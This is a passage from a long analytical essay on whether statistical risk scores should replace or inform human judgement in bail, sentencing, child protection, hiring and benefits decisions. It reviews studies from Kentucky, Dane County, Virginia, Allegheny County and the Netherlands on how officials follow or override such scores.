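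The result also concerns a single algorithm built for research. In the randomised trial in Dane County, following the Public Safety Assessment's recommendations alone would have produced more false positives than the judges did.

### Which judges make systematic mistakes

Kleinberg and his colleagues pooled all the judges, so they had to assume that the judges shared the same goals and had equally good private information. Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, devised a test that examines each judge separately and needs neither assumption.

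To run the test, researchers first choose which facts may affect a judge's values. Suppose she may be more lenient towards young defendants for reasons unrelated to risk, but cares about earlier missed hearings only as a sign of what defendants will do next. Then, among defendants of the same age, she should release the ones she thinks less risky. If a group she released misses court more often than a group of the same age she detained could have, she has ranked them wrongly, and neither her values nor her private information can justify the ranking. Researchers use the comparison with more lenient judges to set an upper limit on how often the detained group would have missed court.

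*Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) applied this test to the 25 busiest judges in the New York data, who decided 243,118 cases.

| Facts that may affect the judge's values | Judges who fail the test | After correcting for testing 25 judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 (48%) | 6 (24%) |
| Race | 12 (48%) | 6 (24%) |
| Race and age | 12 (48%) | 5 (20%) |
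| Race and felony charge | 14 (56%) | 8 (32%) |

The often-quoted finding that at least 20% of judges make systematic prediction mistakes therefore refers to at least five of these 25. The figure is a minimum because the test detects only mistakes that no private information could explain. But it depends on the assumption about values. A judge who is reluctant to jail married people might fail the test without predicting badly, since the data don't record marriage.

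Judges who failed the test reacted too little to the difference between very safe and very risky defendants, and their clearest errors all involved the safest or riskiest fifth. Every judge's decisions passed for the middle 60% of the risk range.

Whether a statistical rule improves on judges' decisions can depend on how many of the cases it decides. Rambachan simulated a rule deciding cases in place of judges who made systematic mistakes, and measured the result by a weighted average of missed hearings and detentions, using the least favourable figures the data allowed. When the rule decided only the extreme cases where the mistakes occurred, it was never worse than the judges and was up to 20% better. When it decided every case, the result depended on how the policymaker weighed the two harms, and for some weights the rule was up to 25% worse than the judges.

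Even for judges who predict badly, the evidence supports replacing some of their decisions more clearly than replacing all of them. The decisions studied also predate 2019, when New York substantially changed its bail law, so the data can't show whether its judges still make the same mistakes.

### The limits of predicting individual lives

The accuracy premise could be true even if both predictors are poor, because it only compares them. The best-known test of how well anyone can predict the course of a life is the Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik, Ian Lundberg and colleagues reported in 2020. It used data from a study that had followed more than 4,000 families with a child born in a large US city around 2000. In the challenge, 160 research teams received thousands of facts about these families, from the child's birth to age 9, and tried to predict six outcomes at age 15,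 including the child's school grades, eviction and whether the main caregiver had lost a job.

The researchers scored each entry by R², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for always guessing the average. The best entries scored only about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. At an R² of 0.2, the typical error is about 11% smaller than when guessing the average. A simple regression with four well-chosen facts did almost as well as the best machine-learning entries.

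Lundberg and colleagues later interviewed 40 of the families to find out why, and published the results in 2024. Some of the error came from having too few families to learn from, which more data could reduce. Some came from events after the last survey or facts that no survey had asked about, which no algorithm can recover from the same data.

No caseworkers or teachers competed in the challenge, so it doesn't show that experts would have done better. The comparison of formulas with experts gives some reason to expect that experts would have done worse. But the challenge's results lower the gain in accuracy an institution can expect from replacing judgement with forecasts. If the better predictor is only slightly better than guessing the average, that gain may be too small to outweigh drawbacks such as denying people a hearing.

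Tools can also fall short of the accuracy that formulas achieve in research, so each product needs its own evidence. Narayanan (2026) writes in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that, as far as he knows, vendors of automated hiring tools have never allowed independent tests of whether their products predict job performance. Journalists testing one product that scores video interviews found that it gave the same video a much higher score after they digitally added a bookshelf to the background. *Psychological AI* reports that COMPAS, which uses more than 130 inputs, predicts no better than low-paid online workers with little or no experience of the task. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi caution that those workers got immediate feedback on each prediction, which judges don't, and that people did considerably worse in studies without it.

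### Whether the decision turns on a prediction

In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2024), Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan criticise the step from forecast to decision. They define predictive optimisation as using machine learning to predict an individual's future and making decisions about that person based on the prediction. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages to find real uses, chose eight with serious consequences, and argued that all eight shared the same flaws and that redesign would not easily remove them.

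One flaw in this argument is that a good prediction need not lead to a good decision. The decision depends on the effects of the available actions, which a risk score doesn't estimate. Even a more accurate score would not show that a defendant needs only a text-message reminder or a lift to get to court.

Another flaw is a gap between the institution's goals and what the data measure. Bail law is concerned with public safety, but risk tools learn from arrests and convictions. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* notes that people who behave the same way may be arrested at different rates depending on where they live. A tool can therefore predict arrests accurately and still misjudge who is dangerous.

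Narayanan also raises an objection that would apply even to a perfect forecast. Detaining people for what they might do is a form of "precrime", and some legal theorists think it fails to treat defendants as responsible agents who can choose to obey the law. If they are right, even an accurate high risk score doesn't justify jail. Narayanan doesn't take a side, but he argues that a fairer or more accurate tool wouldn't settle the debate.

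In sentencing, the premise is weaker still. Solove and Matsumi observe that there can be a correct answer about whether someone committed a crime, but not about how long the sentence should be. The length depends on what punishment is for and how much weight a court should give to preventing reoffending compared with other aims. Whether someone reoffends also depends partly on the sentence, including whom he meets in prison and whether he gets any education there. A court therefore can't base its choice between sentences on a single risk score calculated in advance.

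Defenders of replacement can answer some of these objections. Developers could estimate the effects of reminders and jail separately, and a legislature could decide in advance how much weight each aim should have. A rule built on those choices might decide cases well, but people would still have to make the judgements that are unimportant according to the premise, only earlier and for everyone at once. The premise is closest to true where the legal aim is narrow, there are few possible actions and the outcome can be checked later. Bail decisions have more of these features than most decisions about people, which is why researchers study them so much.

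### The broken leg

Meehl himself gave the standard example of a case where an expert should overrule a formula. Suppose a formula predicts from a professor's habits that he will almost certainly go to the cinema on Friday. Someone who learns that he has just broken his leg should predict that he will stay at home, because the formula does not account for the injury and its effect is obvious.

The broken-leg example supports overriding a formula only when a reliable fact is missing from its data and is strong enough to change the prediction. Defenders of formulas accept such exceptions but think that experts find them far too often. For example, a judge who notices that a defendant looks nervous has a fact the formula lacks, but it may not help her predict whether he will return to court.

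The disagreement is therefore about how often overrides are right. Suppose a formula is correct in 800 of 1,000 yes-or-no predictions, and an expert reverses 50 of them. The total rises to 830 if 40 of her reversals are correct, and falls to 790 if only 20 are. She breaks even at 25, assuming both kinds of error are equally bad. How accurately she would have predicted the other 950 cases makes no difference, so she can be a worse predictor than the formula overall and still improve its results.

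The 136 studies of formulas and experts don't answer this question directly. Most of the experts had extra information and still failed to beat the formula, which suggests they found few real broken legs or missed them among false ones. But they made their own predictions from scratch. An expert who sees the formula's prediction first and only has to decide whether the case is an exception has a different and perhaps easier task.

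To settle whether overrides improve on the forecast alone, researchers would need to compare outcomes with and without overrides in similar cases. Ordinary court records allow only part of this comparison because they show how defendants behave after release only for those who were released, a problem known as selective labels. A study based on these records would count a judge's mistakes when she releases people against the tool's advice but miss her mistakes when she detains people against it.

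Random assignment can help fill the gap. A court could randomly assign similar cases to judges who override at different rates, or let the tool's recommendation stand in a random share of the cases where a judge wants to override it. Judges would also have to record their reasons before the outcome is known. If overrides based on, say, a confirmed hospital stay usually turned out well and those based on demeanour didn't, a court could allow overrides for the first reason but not the second. Premise 3 would then be false of some reasons for overriding and true of others. Its truth may also depend on the judge, since a minority of judges in one bail study made better decisions than the algorithm they overrode.

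### Using both

One response is to give experts the forecast and let them combine it with what they know. Solove and Matsumi call this the "Better Together Argument". Courts have relied on it. When a defendant named Loomis objected to a judge's use of COMPAS at his sentencing, the Wisconsin Supreme Court replied that the tool gave the judge "more complete information".

Grove and Meehl thought that this compromise avoided the question. A dental school may have both an equation and an admissions committee, but if the equation predicts that an applicant will fail and the committee predicts that she will succeed, the school has to decide which to follow. If it always follows the committee, the equation has no effect when the two disagree. A mixed policy faces the broken-leg problem again, because it can work only if the committee can reliably tell when the equation is wrong.

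Solove and Matsumi reject the argument for nearly the opposite reason. They think people often combine forecasts with other information badly, trusting the forecast too much and giving extra weight to the factors it includes. Departing from the algorithm may also require a long justification that following it doesn't. They cite an experiment by Engel and Grgić-Hlača that tested the Wisconsin court's remedy, a set of written warnings about the limits of COMPAS. The warnings had no significant effect on participants' decisions.

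If people use forecasts badly, an institution could remove either the person or the forecast. Grove and Meehl would generally keep the forecast, because they have in mind tasks whose outcomes can prove a prediction right or wrong. Solove and Matsumi are more inclined to keep the person, because they have in mind decisions such as sentencing, where accuracy is only one aim and may not be the main one. Evidence about how badly people combine forecasts with their own judgement can't settle which view is right for a given decision.

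The fall in injuries in the Colorado trial suggests that combining forecasts with human judgement is not always bad. Investigating every family above a cut-off might have worked better or worse, but the trial didn't test that.

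## Where judgement goes when prediction is automated

Some economists expect cheaper prediction to make judgement more valuable, while those who argue for replacing judgement see the formula and the expert as rivals for the same task. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, compare cheaper prediction to the spreadsheet, which took over the bookkeeper's recalculations but made accountants and analysts far more productive. In economists' terms, prediction and judgement are complements if improving one raises the other's value, and substitutes if improving one lowers the other's value.

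### A model of prediction and judgement

In the model, judgement means working out how good each action would be in each possible situation. For example, a bank that receives a forecast of card fraud must also know how bad it is to refuse an honest customer and how bad it is to approve a thief's payment. Finding this out takes time and effort.

An invented medical example illustrates the model. A patient has one of two equally likely conditions. Leaving either untreated is worth 6 to her. Surgery is worth 10 or 0 in each condition, depending on how she would weigh the relief against the after-effects. Until she and her doctor have thought this through, the two values are equally likely.

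A test that identifies her condition gives a perfect prediction, but it is worth nothing without judgement, because surgery still has an expected value of 5 and she gets 6 by leaving the condition alone. Suppose instead that she and her doctor have no test but can work out the value of surgery in both conditions at no cost. She then chooses surgery only if it is better in both, which happens a quarter of the time, and the average result is 7. With both the test and judgement, she has surgery whenever it is better for the condition she actually has, and the average rises to 8.

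In the model, the longer people spend on judgement, the less the outcome is worth. The table shows the results of applying the model's equations to the same patient.

| Share of value left after judging one condition | Average value without the test | Average value with the test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0 |
| 80% | 6.0 | 6.4 | 0.4 |
| 90% | 6.1 | 7.2 | 1.1 |
| 100% | 7.0 | 8.0 | 1.0 |

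At 70%, judgement is so slow that it isn't worth doing even with the test. As judgement gets easier, the test becomes more valuable, so the two are complements. The relationship reverses near the bottom of the table because the test spares the patient and her doctor from having to judge both conditions, which helps less when judging takes almost no time. Agrawal and colleagues summarise their result as prediction and judgement being complements as long as judgement isn't too difficult, but they also prove that the two become substitutes when judgement is easy enough.

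### When machines take over the judgement too

In their model, Agrawal and colleagues assume that only people can judge, but they relax this assumption when they discuss automation. They divide cases into three groups. In common situations, designers already know the best action and can program it. When the forecast doesn't distinguish between situations, the best choice is a default, which a machine can also apply. People judge the cases in between, where the forecast is good but nobody has yet worked out what to do.

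Better prediction can first increase the demand for human judgement and then make it possible to automate most of it. Suppose an agency has 1,000 cases and people judge 150 of them. A better forecast moves another 100 out of the default group, so people now judge 250. If designers then study those decisions and write rules for 200 of the cases, people judge only the remaining 50.

The economists' claim therefore fails where someone can write down the payoffs in advance. It may also fail where a program can learn them from past choices, as the college admissions models partly did. But past choices reflect both what people wanted and the mistakes they made. To identify a judge's errors, Rambachan first had to assume which facts could affect her values. A program that infers her values from her decisions needs similar assumptions.

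Even if judgement becomes more valuable, the professional who used to exercise it may not benefit. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said it was no longer worth training radiologists. Agrawal and colleagues reply that someone must still weigh the benefits and harms of a biopsy, even if a machine reads the scan. They leave open whether this will be the radiologist, another doctor later in the process, or someone in a new job that combines radiology and pathology.

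### The judgement inside a cut-off

When there are only two possible actions, designers can reduce the payoffs to a single number. Let p be the probability that a child in a family will come to harm without an investigation. Let C_FP be the cost of a needless investigation and C_FN the cost of missing a child who needed one, and assume that correct decisions cost nothing. Investigating has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and not investigating has an expected cost of p × C_FN. The agency should investigate when the first is smaller, which means when

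p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The table applies this to a family with a score of 0.35.

| | A missed case is four times as bad | The errors are equally bad |
|---|---|---|
| Costs (C_FP and C_FN) | 1 and 4 | 1 and 1 |
| Cut-off | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Expected cost of investigating | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Expected cost of not investigating | 1.40 | 0.35 |
| Decision | Investigate | Do not investigate |

Albright treats recommendations separately from predictions because the forecast is the same in both columns. Whoever sets the relative weight of the two errors has made the judgement for this family and for every other family with a score between 0.20 and 0.50.

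An agency's choice of cut-off implies a judgement about how bad a missed case is compared with a needless investigation, even if the agency never discusses it. A cut-off of 0.10 implies that a missed case is nine times as bad. In Pennington County, lowering the cut-off from 5 to 4 would flag 145 more people wrongly and 95 more correctly. That would be an improvement only if missing an arrest were more than about 1.5 times as bad as wrongly flagging someone.

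Narayanan points out that researchers who compare judges with algorithms usually avoid choosing a ratio between the harm of detention and the harm of crime. He describes one exception, a survey in which Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. Respondents considered even short periods in jail so bad that detention would be justified only for people extremely likely to commit serious crimes. Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing risk tool could identify such people. Other ways of asking might give different answers, but the survey suggests that a court could have an accurate tool and still set its cut-off for detention far too low.

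The formula is also based on the assumption that each error is equally harmful for everyone. Narayanan gives the example of two students whom a model rates as likely to drop out of college. One is struggling with the work, and the other plans to leave to run a start-up with outside investment. Academic help would be much more useful to the first student, even if their scores are identical.

### Choices made before anyone sees a score

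Designers also make a judgement when they choose which outcome to predict. US health systems use commercial algorithms to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of these algorithms in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). It predicted the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for illness. Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on equally sick white patients. As a result, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score.

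Correcting this would raise Black patients' share of those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. If the number of places stayed the same, at least 288 of every 1,000 would go to different people. The study covered one algorithm at one academic medical centre, as *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. A more accurate forecast of cost would not have solved the problem, and a doctor could not easily have corrected it from the score without knowing that a low score might mean past undertreatment.

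Choosing an outcome can also settle a moral dispute with little public discussion. A hospital allocating organs for transplant might want to save as many years of life as possible, but also to consider whether some patients have a stronger claim than others. Narayanan argues that algorithmic allocation has favoured the first kind of aim, and that this large change in medical ethics happened without much public awareness.

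Designers make similar choices about training data. In the college admissions experiment, adding one more year of data on past applicants changed most people's scores. Designers also decide which facts a model may use. Lee and colleagues cite earlier research at the same university, which found that removing race from the data made the top-ranked group less diverse without meaningfully improving its academic merit. In her work on police surveillance, Sarah Brayne raises the problem that a model trained on arrests can send more patrols to places officers already watch closely.

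Designers then choose what appears on the screen. The admissions models estimated each applicant's probability of admission, but officers saw a score based only on the applicant's rank. The university rejected most applicants with top scores, even though a 10 looks like a near-certain admission. Two applicants with almost the same probability could also get different scores if they fell on opposite sides of a boundary.

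### From street-level to system-level bureaucracy

Political scientists described judgement moving in a similar way before machine learning became common. In 1980 Michael Lipsky used the term "street-level bureaucrats" for public employees, such as welfare workers and police officers, who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion. He argued that their everyday decisions and routines effectively become public policy, whatever the legislature intended.

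Bovens and Zouridis traced what happened to this discretion in Dutch student grants. Officials once knew many of the students and sometimes phoned to ask how they were doing. But they could also be arbitrary. They might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and one department head decided that a student could pay for his own education after seeing him arrive by car. The table shows how the work changed.

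| Stage | What officials did | Who or what decided a routine case |
|---|---|---|
| Street-level, until the mid-1960s | Assessed each student's circumstances | The official |
| Towards screen-level, by the early 1980s | Accepted or rejected the computer's proposal | Formally the official, in practice mostly the computer |
| Screen-level, from 1986 | Typed in students' forms | The computer |
| Towards system-level, from the late 1990s | Maintained systems and answered questions | The computer, using data that students entered |

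System designers now had to interpret vague legal terms to write them into code, and their interpretation applied to everyone. The designers of the grants system translated the rules on travel expenses into an algorithm, but an administrative court rejected their interpretation.

Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020), in *Automated Discretion*, report that a computer made 77% of Dutch child-benefit decisions in 2014 and decides about 90% of the 11 million tax returns filed each year. Officials handle the rest, but software selects many of those cases by flagging a risk of fraud.

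Most of these systems apply fixed legal rules and do not forecast anything, so they are imperfect evidence about predictive tools. Bovens and Zouridis thought automation suited laws with an "if this, then that" structure much better than laws that only list interests for an official to weigh. A forecast with a cut-off can turn the second kind of law into the first. For example, "detain people who are dangerous" becomes "detain people who score above 5", and someone has to decide that a score above 5 means dangerous.

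### Discretion out of sight

Judgement can also stay with frontline staff but become harder to see. Brayne and Christin did fieldwork in a large urban police department and a midsized criminal court. In both, staff feared that predictive tools would devalue their experience and let managers watch them more closely. They resisted by dragging their feet and obscuring data. Police officers were under more pressure to use the tools, while legal professionals could ignore them without consequences. Brayne and Christin argue that as discretion became less visible, it also became less accountable.

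Fieldwork in one department and one court can't establish how common this is, but other research has similar findings. Zouridis and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Jorna and Wagenaar, which found that officials in system-level agencies still had discretion in interpreting rules, and that computers had hidden this discretion rather than moved it. Narayanan cites evidence that frontline officials sometimes manipulate an algorithm's inputs to get a result they consider just.

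Such manipulation makes agreement rates even harder to interpret. Suppose a benefits official thinks a family deserves help and answers an ambiguous question on the form so that the system approves the claim. The record shows that she followed the system's recommendation, although her own judgement determined the result.

Predictive tools do not always centralise decisions. *Algorithmic crime prevention. From abstract police to precision policing* found that a police force could use abstract predictions without becoming more centralised or more distant from the community, depending on how local officers applied them.

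### Whether relocation is displacement

A child-protection worker used to weigh a needless visit against a missed case for each family. Once someone writes a cut-off into the software, the tool applies that person's answer instead. This is still a human judgement, but it displaces the worker's own on that question. The benefits official who adjusts her answers, by contrast, still decides the case herself.

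Whether this kind of displacement is objectionable depends partly on who had the right to decide. Kentucky's legislature could reasonably claim that the acceptable level of risk was a public question it had previously left to judges. A software team that picks a cut-off because the program requires one has no comparable claim to decide. Dutch ministers and senior managers formally approve their engineers' proposals, but Zouridis and colleagues found that the engineers had considerable freedom in practice.

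The best argument for making choices centrally is that people can examine and correct them in one place. A court can reject one interpretation of travel expenses, and researchers can test one algorithm for racial bias. Finding the same faults in hundreds of officials' decisions would mean comparing thousands of files. A central rule also prevents individual officials from giving someone a discount for being able to sew. But centralisation doesn't guarantee that anyone can inspect the rule. Programmers had added to the Dutch tax and child-benefit systems over many years, and even the IT experts could not separate the decision rules from the rest of the process.

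An official close to the person affected can use judgement to respond to facts nobody anticipated. Dutch prosecutors could once reduce a speeding fine if a driver showed convincingly that a traffic sign was missing. The law no longer allowed this under the automated system. Narayanan cites Ali Alkhatib and Michael Bernstein, who observe that an official can use an unfamiliar case to refine her understanding of a policy. An algorithm applies its existing boundary until it receives feedback or new training data.

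Central choices are also difficult because people may not know their values in advance. The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in 1959 that administrators discover how they weigh, say, speed against accuracy only by comparing particular policies. A child-protection director might not know whether a missed case is four or nine times as bad as a needless investigation. She could still have a firm opinion after seeing how many families her agency would investigate, and how many children it would miss, at each cut-off.

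These arguments support setting the general ratio of costs centrally and in public, while letting someone close to the case make exceptions. That person can help only if the case reaches them. After 1986, the Dutch student-grants agency kept a few officials with discretion in its objections department, but they saw an application only if the student formally objected, so a student who didn't realise that the computer had made a mistake would never have reached them.

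## What officials and managers do when they are given a score

Most officials and managers who are given a score can depart from it, and field studies find that they often do. Researchers have measured both how much a tool changes decisions and whether it improves them, and one doesn't always accompany the other. In the child-protection trial in Colorado, the tool led to fewer injured children, with almost no change in the number of investigations. In the bail trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, the tool changed some decisions but made no detectable difference to missed hearings or new arrests. The largest reported effect on decisions comes from Kentucky.

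### Kentucky: the same prediction with a recommendation added

Albright studied about 131,000 bail decisions between March 2011 and June 2013. The scoring method stayed the same throughout, but a June 2011 law added a recommendation to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. The law recommended nothing for high-risk defendants, so Albright used them as a comparison group. Relative to that group, release without money bail rose by 15 percentage points for low- and moderate-risk defendants, from a base of 31%. Judges still required money bail in about half of the cases where the law recommended against it.

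Some of this rise could have come from the prediction, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. To separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the prediction, Albright compared defendants who scored 13, the top of the moderate range, with those who scored 14, the bottom of the high range. After the law took effect, defendants who scored 13 were 12.7 percentage points more likely to be released without money bail. Before the law, when the two groups had different risk labels but no recommendation, the gap was already 6.5 percentage points. The recommendation therefore seems to have added about 6.2 percentage points.

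She then checked the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. The gap there was 7.9 percentage points before the law and 9.9 after, which suggests that judges had already been using the risk levels in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the other 20%, the recommendation alone had an effect of 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points. Of defendants who scored 14, 16% were released without money bail, so this is a relative increase of 30 to 40%.

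The main weakness is that Albright had less than three months of data from before the law. Few defendants had high scores in those months, so the 6.5-point gap is imprecise. The same law required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences. Albright excluded those offences from the analysis, but other parts of the roughly 150-page bill could still have affected the results.

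### Why a recommendation might matter

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation made judges less liable for mistakes. McKay (2025) points out in *Who decides?* that a judge's mistake is visible only when she releases someone who then misses court or commits a crime. If she jails someone who would have caused no trouble, nobody can tell. When the recommendation is to release, she can share the blame for a visible mistake with the legislature.

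Suppose a judge thinks a defendant has a 20% chance of missing court or being rearrested if released, and she rates the blame she would face as 10 points of harm to her. The expected harm to her from releasing him is then 2 points. If money bail would keep him in jail half the time, and she rates that outcome as 3 points, the expected harm from bail is 1.5 points, so she requires it. If a recommendation to release him removes a third of the blame, the expected harm from release falls to about 1.3 points, and she releases him even though her estimate of his risk hasn't changed.

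To test this, Albright looked at people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors. Judges had little need for a score to see that these defendants were low risk, but release without money bail rose for them too, by about 15 percentage points from 66%. This is good evidence that the recommendation did more than give judges information about risk.

This is weaker evidence that judges were trying to avoid blame. They may have accepted that the legislature had the right to decide how much risk was tolerable, or found it easier to agree than to give a reason for disagreeing. Albright's direct evidence about blame is anecdotal, such as New York City judges saying in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to.

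Other research suggests that recommendations have effects of their own. Albright cites a 2012 study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl, which found that when sentencing guidelines were miscalculated, the mistakenly high or low recommendations changed the sentences judges gave. She also cites David Hausman's finding that release rates in US immigration detention fell by half after the agency removed recommendations to release people. The agency changed its risk predictions at the same time, so Hausman's result doesn't isolate the effect of the recommendations.

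### The Dane County trial

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the Dane County trial. A clerk numbered cases as they arrived, and staff gave the judge a printout of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) and its recommendation only if the case number ended in an even digit. The judge chose mainly between cash bail and a signature bond, which lets a defendant leave without paying anything. The first analyses covered 1,891 cases.

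The judge's decision differed from the tool's recommendation in 24.5% of cases when the judge saw the recommendation, and in about 30% when the judge didn't. Accounts of the trial often give the 30% figure as the rate at which the judge overrode the tool, but the judge couldn't override a recommendation without seeing it.

The judge agreed with the tool more often when given its printout, according to counts published by Ben-Michael and colleagues. When the tool recommended cash bail, the judge imposed it in 43% of cases without the printout and 52% with it. When the tool recommended a signature bond, the judge chose one in 85% and 89% of cases respectively. These shifts nearly cancelled out, so the overall share of defendants given cash bail was about 25% both with and without the printout.

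The Associated Press (2019) reported on a hearing in the county that shows how a recommendation can tip a decision. The defendant had three pending misdemeanour cases, including one over an attack on his fiancée, and had missed a court date. The court commissioner, Brian Asmus, called it "a close call" and said he would "go along with the Public Safety Assessment", which meant a signature bond.

### Did the judge's decisions improve?

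Because of selective labels, researchers can't count the judge's mistakes directly. Random assignment makes it possible to measure the change in mistakes without knowing the total. Both groups should contain about the same share of people who would attend court if given a signature bond. If fewer of these people received one in the printout group, more of them must have received cash bail, which counts as a false positive. Therefore:

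change in false positives = −(change in the share given signature bonds who attended court)

In the counts published by Imai and colleagues, defendants who received signature bonds and attended court fell from 51.6% of cases without the printout to 51.1% with it, so false positives rose by about 0.6 points. False negatives, defendants who received signature bonds and missed court, rose from 23.1% to 23.3%. Total errors rose by 0.8 points, which could easily be chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues adjusted for details of the cases and also found no significant change in accuracy.

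This doesn't rule out a useful improvement. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the raw counts, runs from about 7 points fewer errors to 8 points more.

The PSA did worse than the judge when the researchers compared them directly. No defendant's bail depended on the PSA alone, but the judge had released many people for whom the PSA recommended cash bail, and the researchers could see what those people did. They had to consider a range of possible outcomes only for cases where the judge imposed cash bail and the PSA would not have, which were less than a tenth of the total. Throughout that range, following the PSA would have produced more false positives than the judge's decisions did.

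James Greiner, one of the researchers, thinks the tool's settings were too harsh. If so, the county's table linking scores to recommendations was part of the problem. Imai and colleagues concluded that the recommendations might be too severe unless a new crime was harmful enough to justify them.

It is unclear how many judges took part in the trial. According to Harvard's news article about the research by Ben-Michael and colleagues, a single judge heard the cases. In the trial's interim report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*, Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020) refer to "Commissioners", the court officers who hold these hearings, but don't say how many heard cases. If there was only one, the results may reflect that person's habits more than those of judges in general.

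The interim report also found that the type and amount of bail varied less when the printout was available, but there was no sign in the trial that decisions made with it were more accurate.

In the final report on all 30 months of the trial, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) found modest but statistically significant shifts towards the tool's recommendations. For example, among defendants with a new-arrest score of 5 out of 6, 45% received signature bonds when the printout was available, compared with 58% when it wasn't. They found no significant change in missed hearings, new arrests, days in jail or racial fairness.

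Danser and colleagues suggest two reasons. The scores did not separate risky defendants from safe ones very well in Dane County, and bail seemed to have little effect on behaviour. They estimate that the type of bail made a difference to only about 5% of defendants. If the tool changed 6% of decisions, all in the same direction, it would change what happened in only about 3 of every 1,000 cases, so better advice could hardly have improved these outcomes much.

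### Virginia: judges with other aims

Virginia introduced a risk assessment for sentencing in 2003 to help judges divert low-risk people from prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, compares sentences before and after the change. Judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, but the researchers found no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

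One reason was that judges often departed from the tool for young defendants. Youth raises the risk score, but judges have long treated it as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less to blame. A judge who shortens a 19-year-old's sentence may agree with the prediction and still think a long sentence would be unjust.

Other departures are harder to defend. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges were also more lenient towards defendants who were married or employed, and gave Black defendants longer sentences than the tool's advice would predict. Stevenson and Doleac's simulation suggests that following the tool every time would have reduced imprisonment but slightly increased reoffending, which was broadly the trade-off the legislature wanted.

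The simulation is the weaker part of the study. It assumes that people in prison would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score, so it does not solve the selective labels problem. The comparison over time is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, because other influences on sentencing may have changed too.

### Who overrides well

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang, 2023) examined 62 bail judges who received algorithmic recommendations and were assigned cases more or less at random. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of those did no better than if they had randomly chosen which cases to override. The other 10% did better than the algorithm.

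To find out why, the researchers searched case reports for facts the algorithm didn't use. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, adding these facts to a model made it better at predicting the decisions of the successful judges and worse at predicting those of the others. The successful judges were less likely to release people whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. The less successful judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of whether someone will miss court or be rearrested.

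Both groups used information the tool lacked, but only one chose information that helped. The evidence for this explanation is limited, since 10% of 62 judges is only about six people.

Managers who often overrule a score seem to make worse hires. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service workers. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire a yellow applicant when a green one was available. Workers hired with the test stayed about 15% longer than those hired without it. But managers who overruled the ratings more often hired workers who left sooner, even when they had similar applicants to choose from.

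Managers who made more exceptions tended to hire worse workers, which suggests that many exceptions came from mistakes or personal preferences rather than from noticing something useful about an applicant. However, the firms did not randomly assign managers to make more exceptions, so other differences could explain part of the result. The researchers also judged workers mainly by how long they stayed, which is only one part of being a good employee.

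In a later field experiment, published in 2020, Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha tested the effect of letting merchants at a car-parts retailer override a tool that helped choose stock. The overrides reduced profits overall but increased them for products whose sales were still growing. A new product has little sales history for a program to learn from, so a merchant's knowledge may be more useful for such products.

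### Child protection in Allegheny County

Some child protection workers recognise when a score is wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied Allegheny County's screening tool, which had shown incorrect scores for some referrals because of a technical fault. Workers decided differently after the tool was introduced, but they were less likely to follow it when the displayed score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

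The fault gave the researchers a rare chance to compare a displayed score with the one the model should have produced, but it tested only one kind of error. Workers could look up a family's records and notice that the score did not fit them. That check would not help if the model was working as designed but had learned a misleading pattern.

Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues examined four years of decisions in the same county and interviewed workers for *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022). Under the algorithm alone, the share of Black children referred for investigation would have been 20 percentage points higher than the share of white children. In the workers' actual decisions, the gap was 9 points. Workers said they considered the family's whole situation and adjusted for what they saw as the tool's limitations.

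The 20-point gap comes from a simulated rule that the county did not use, so it doesn't estimate the tool's actual effect on families. A smaller gap also doesn't show that every change was correct. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) cites research by Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, which found that introducing the tool reduced racial disparities compared with earlier practice. Both findings can be true if workers using the tool treated families more equally than either the workers or the algorithm would have alone.

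### A score that appeared only in the morning

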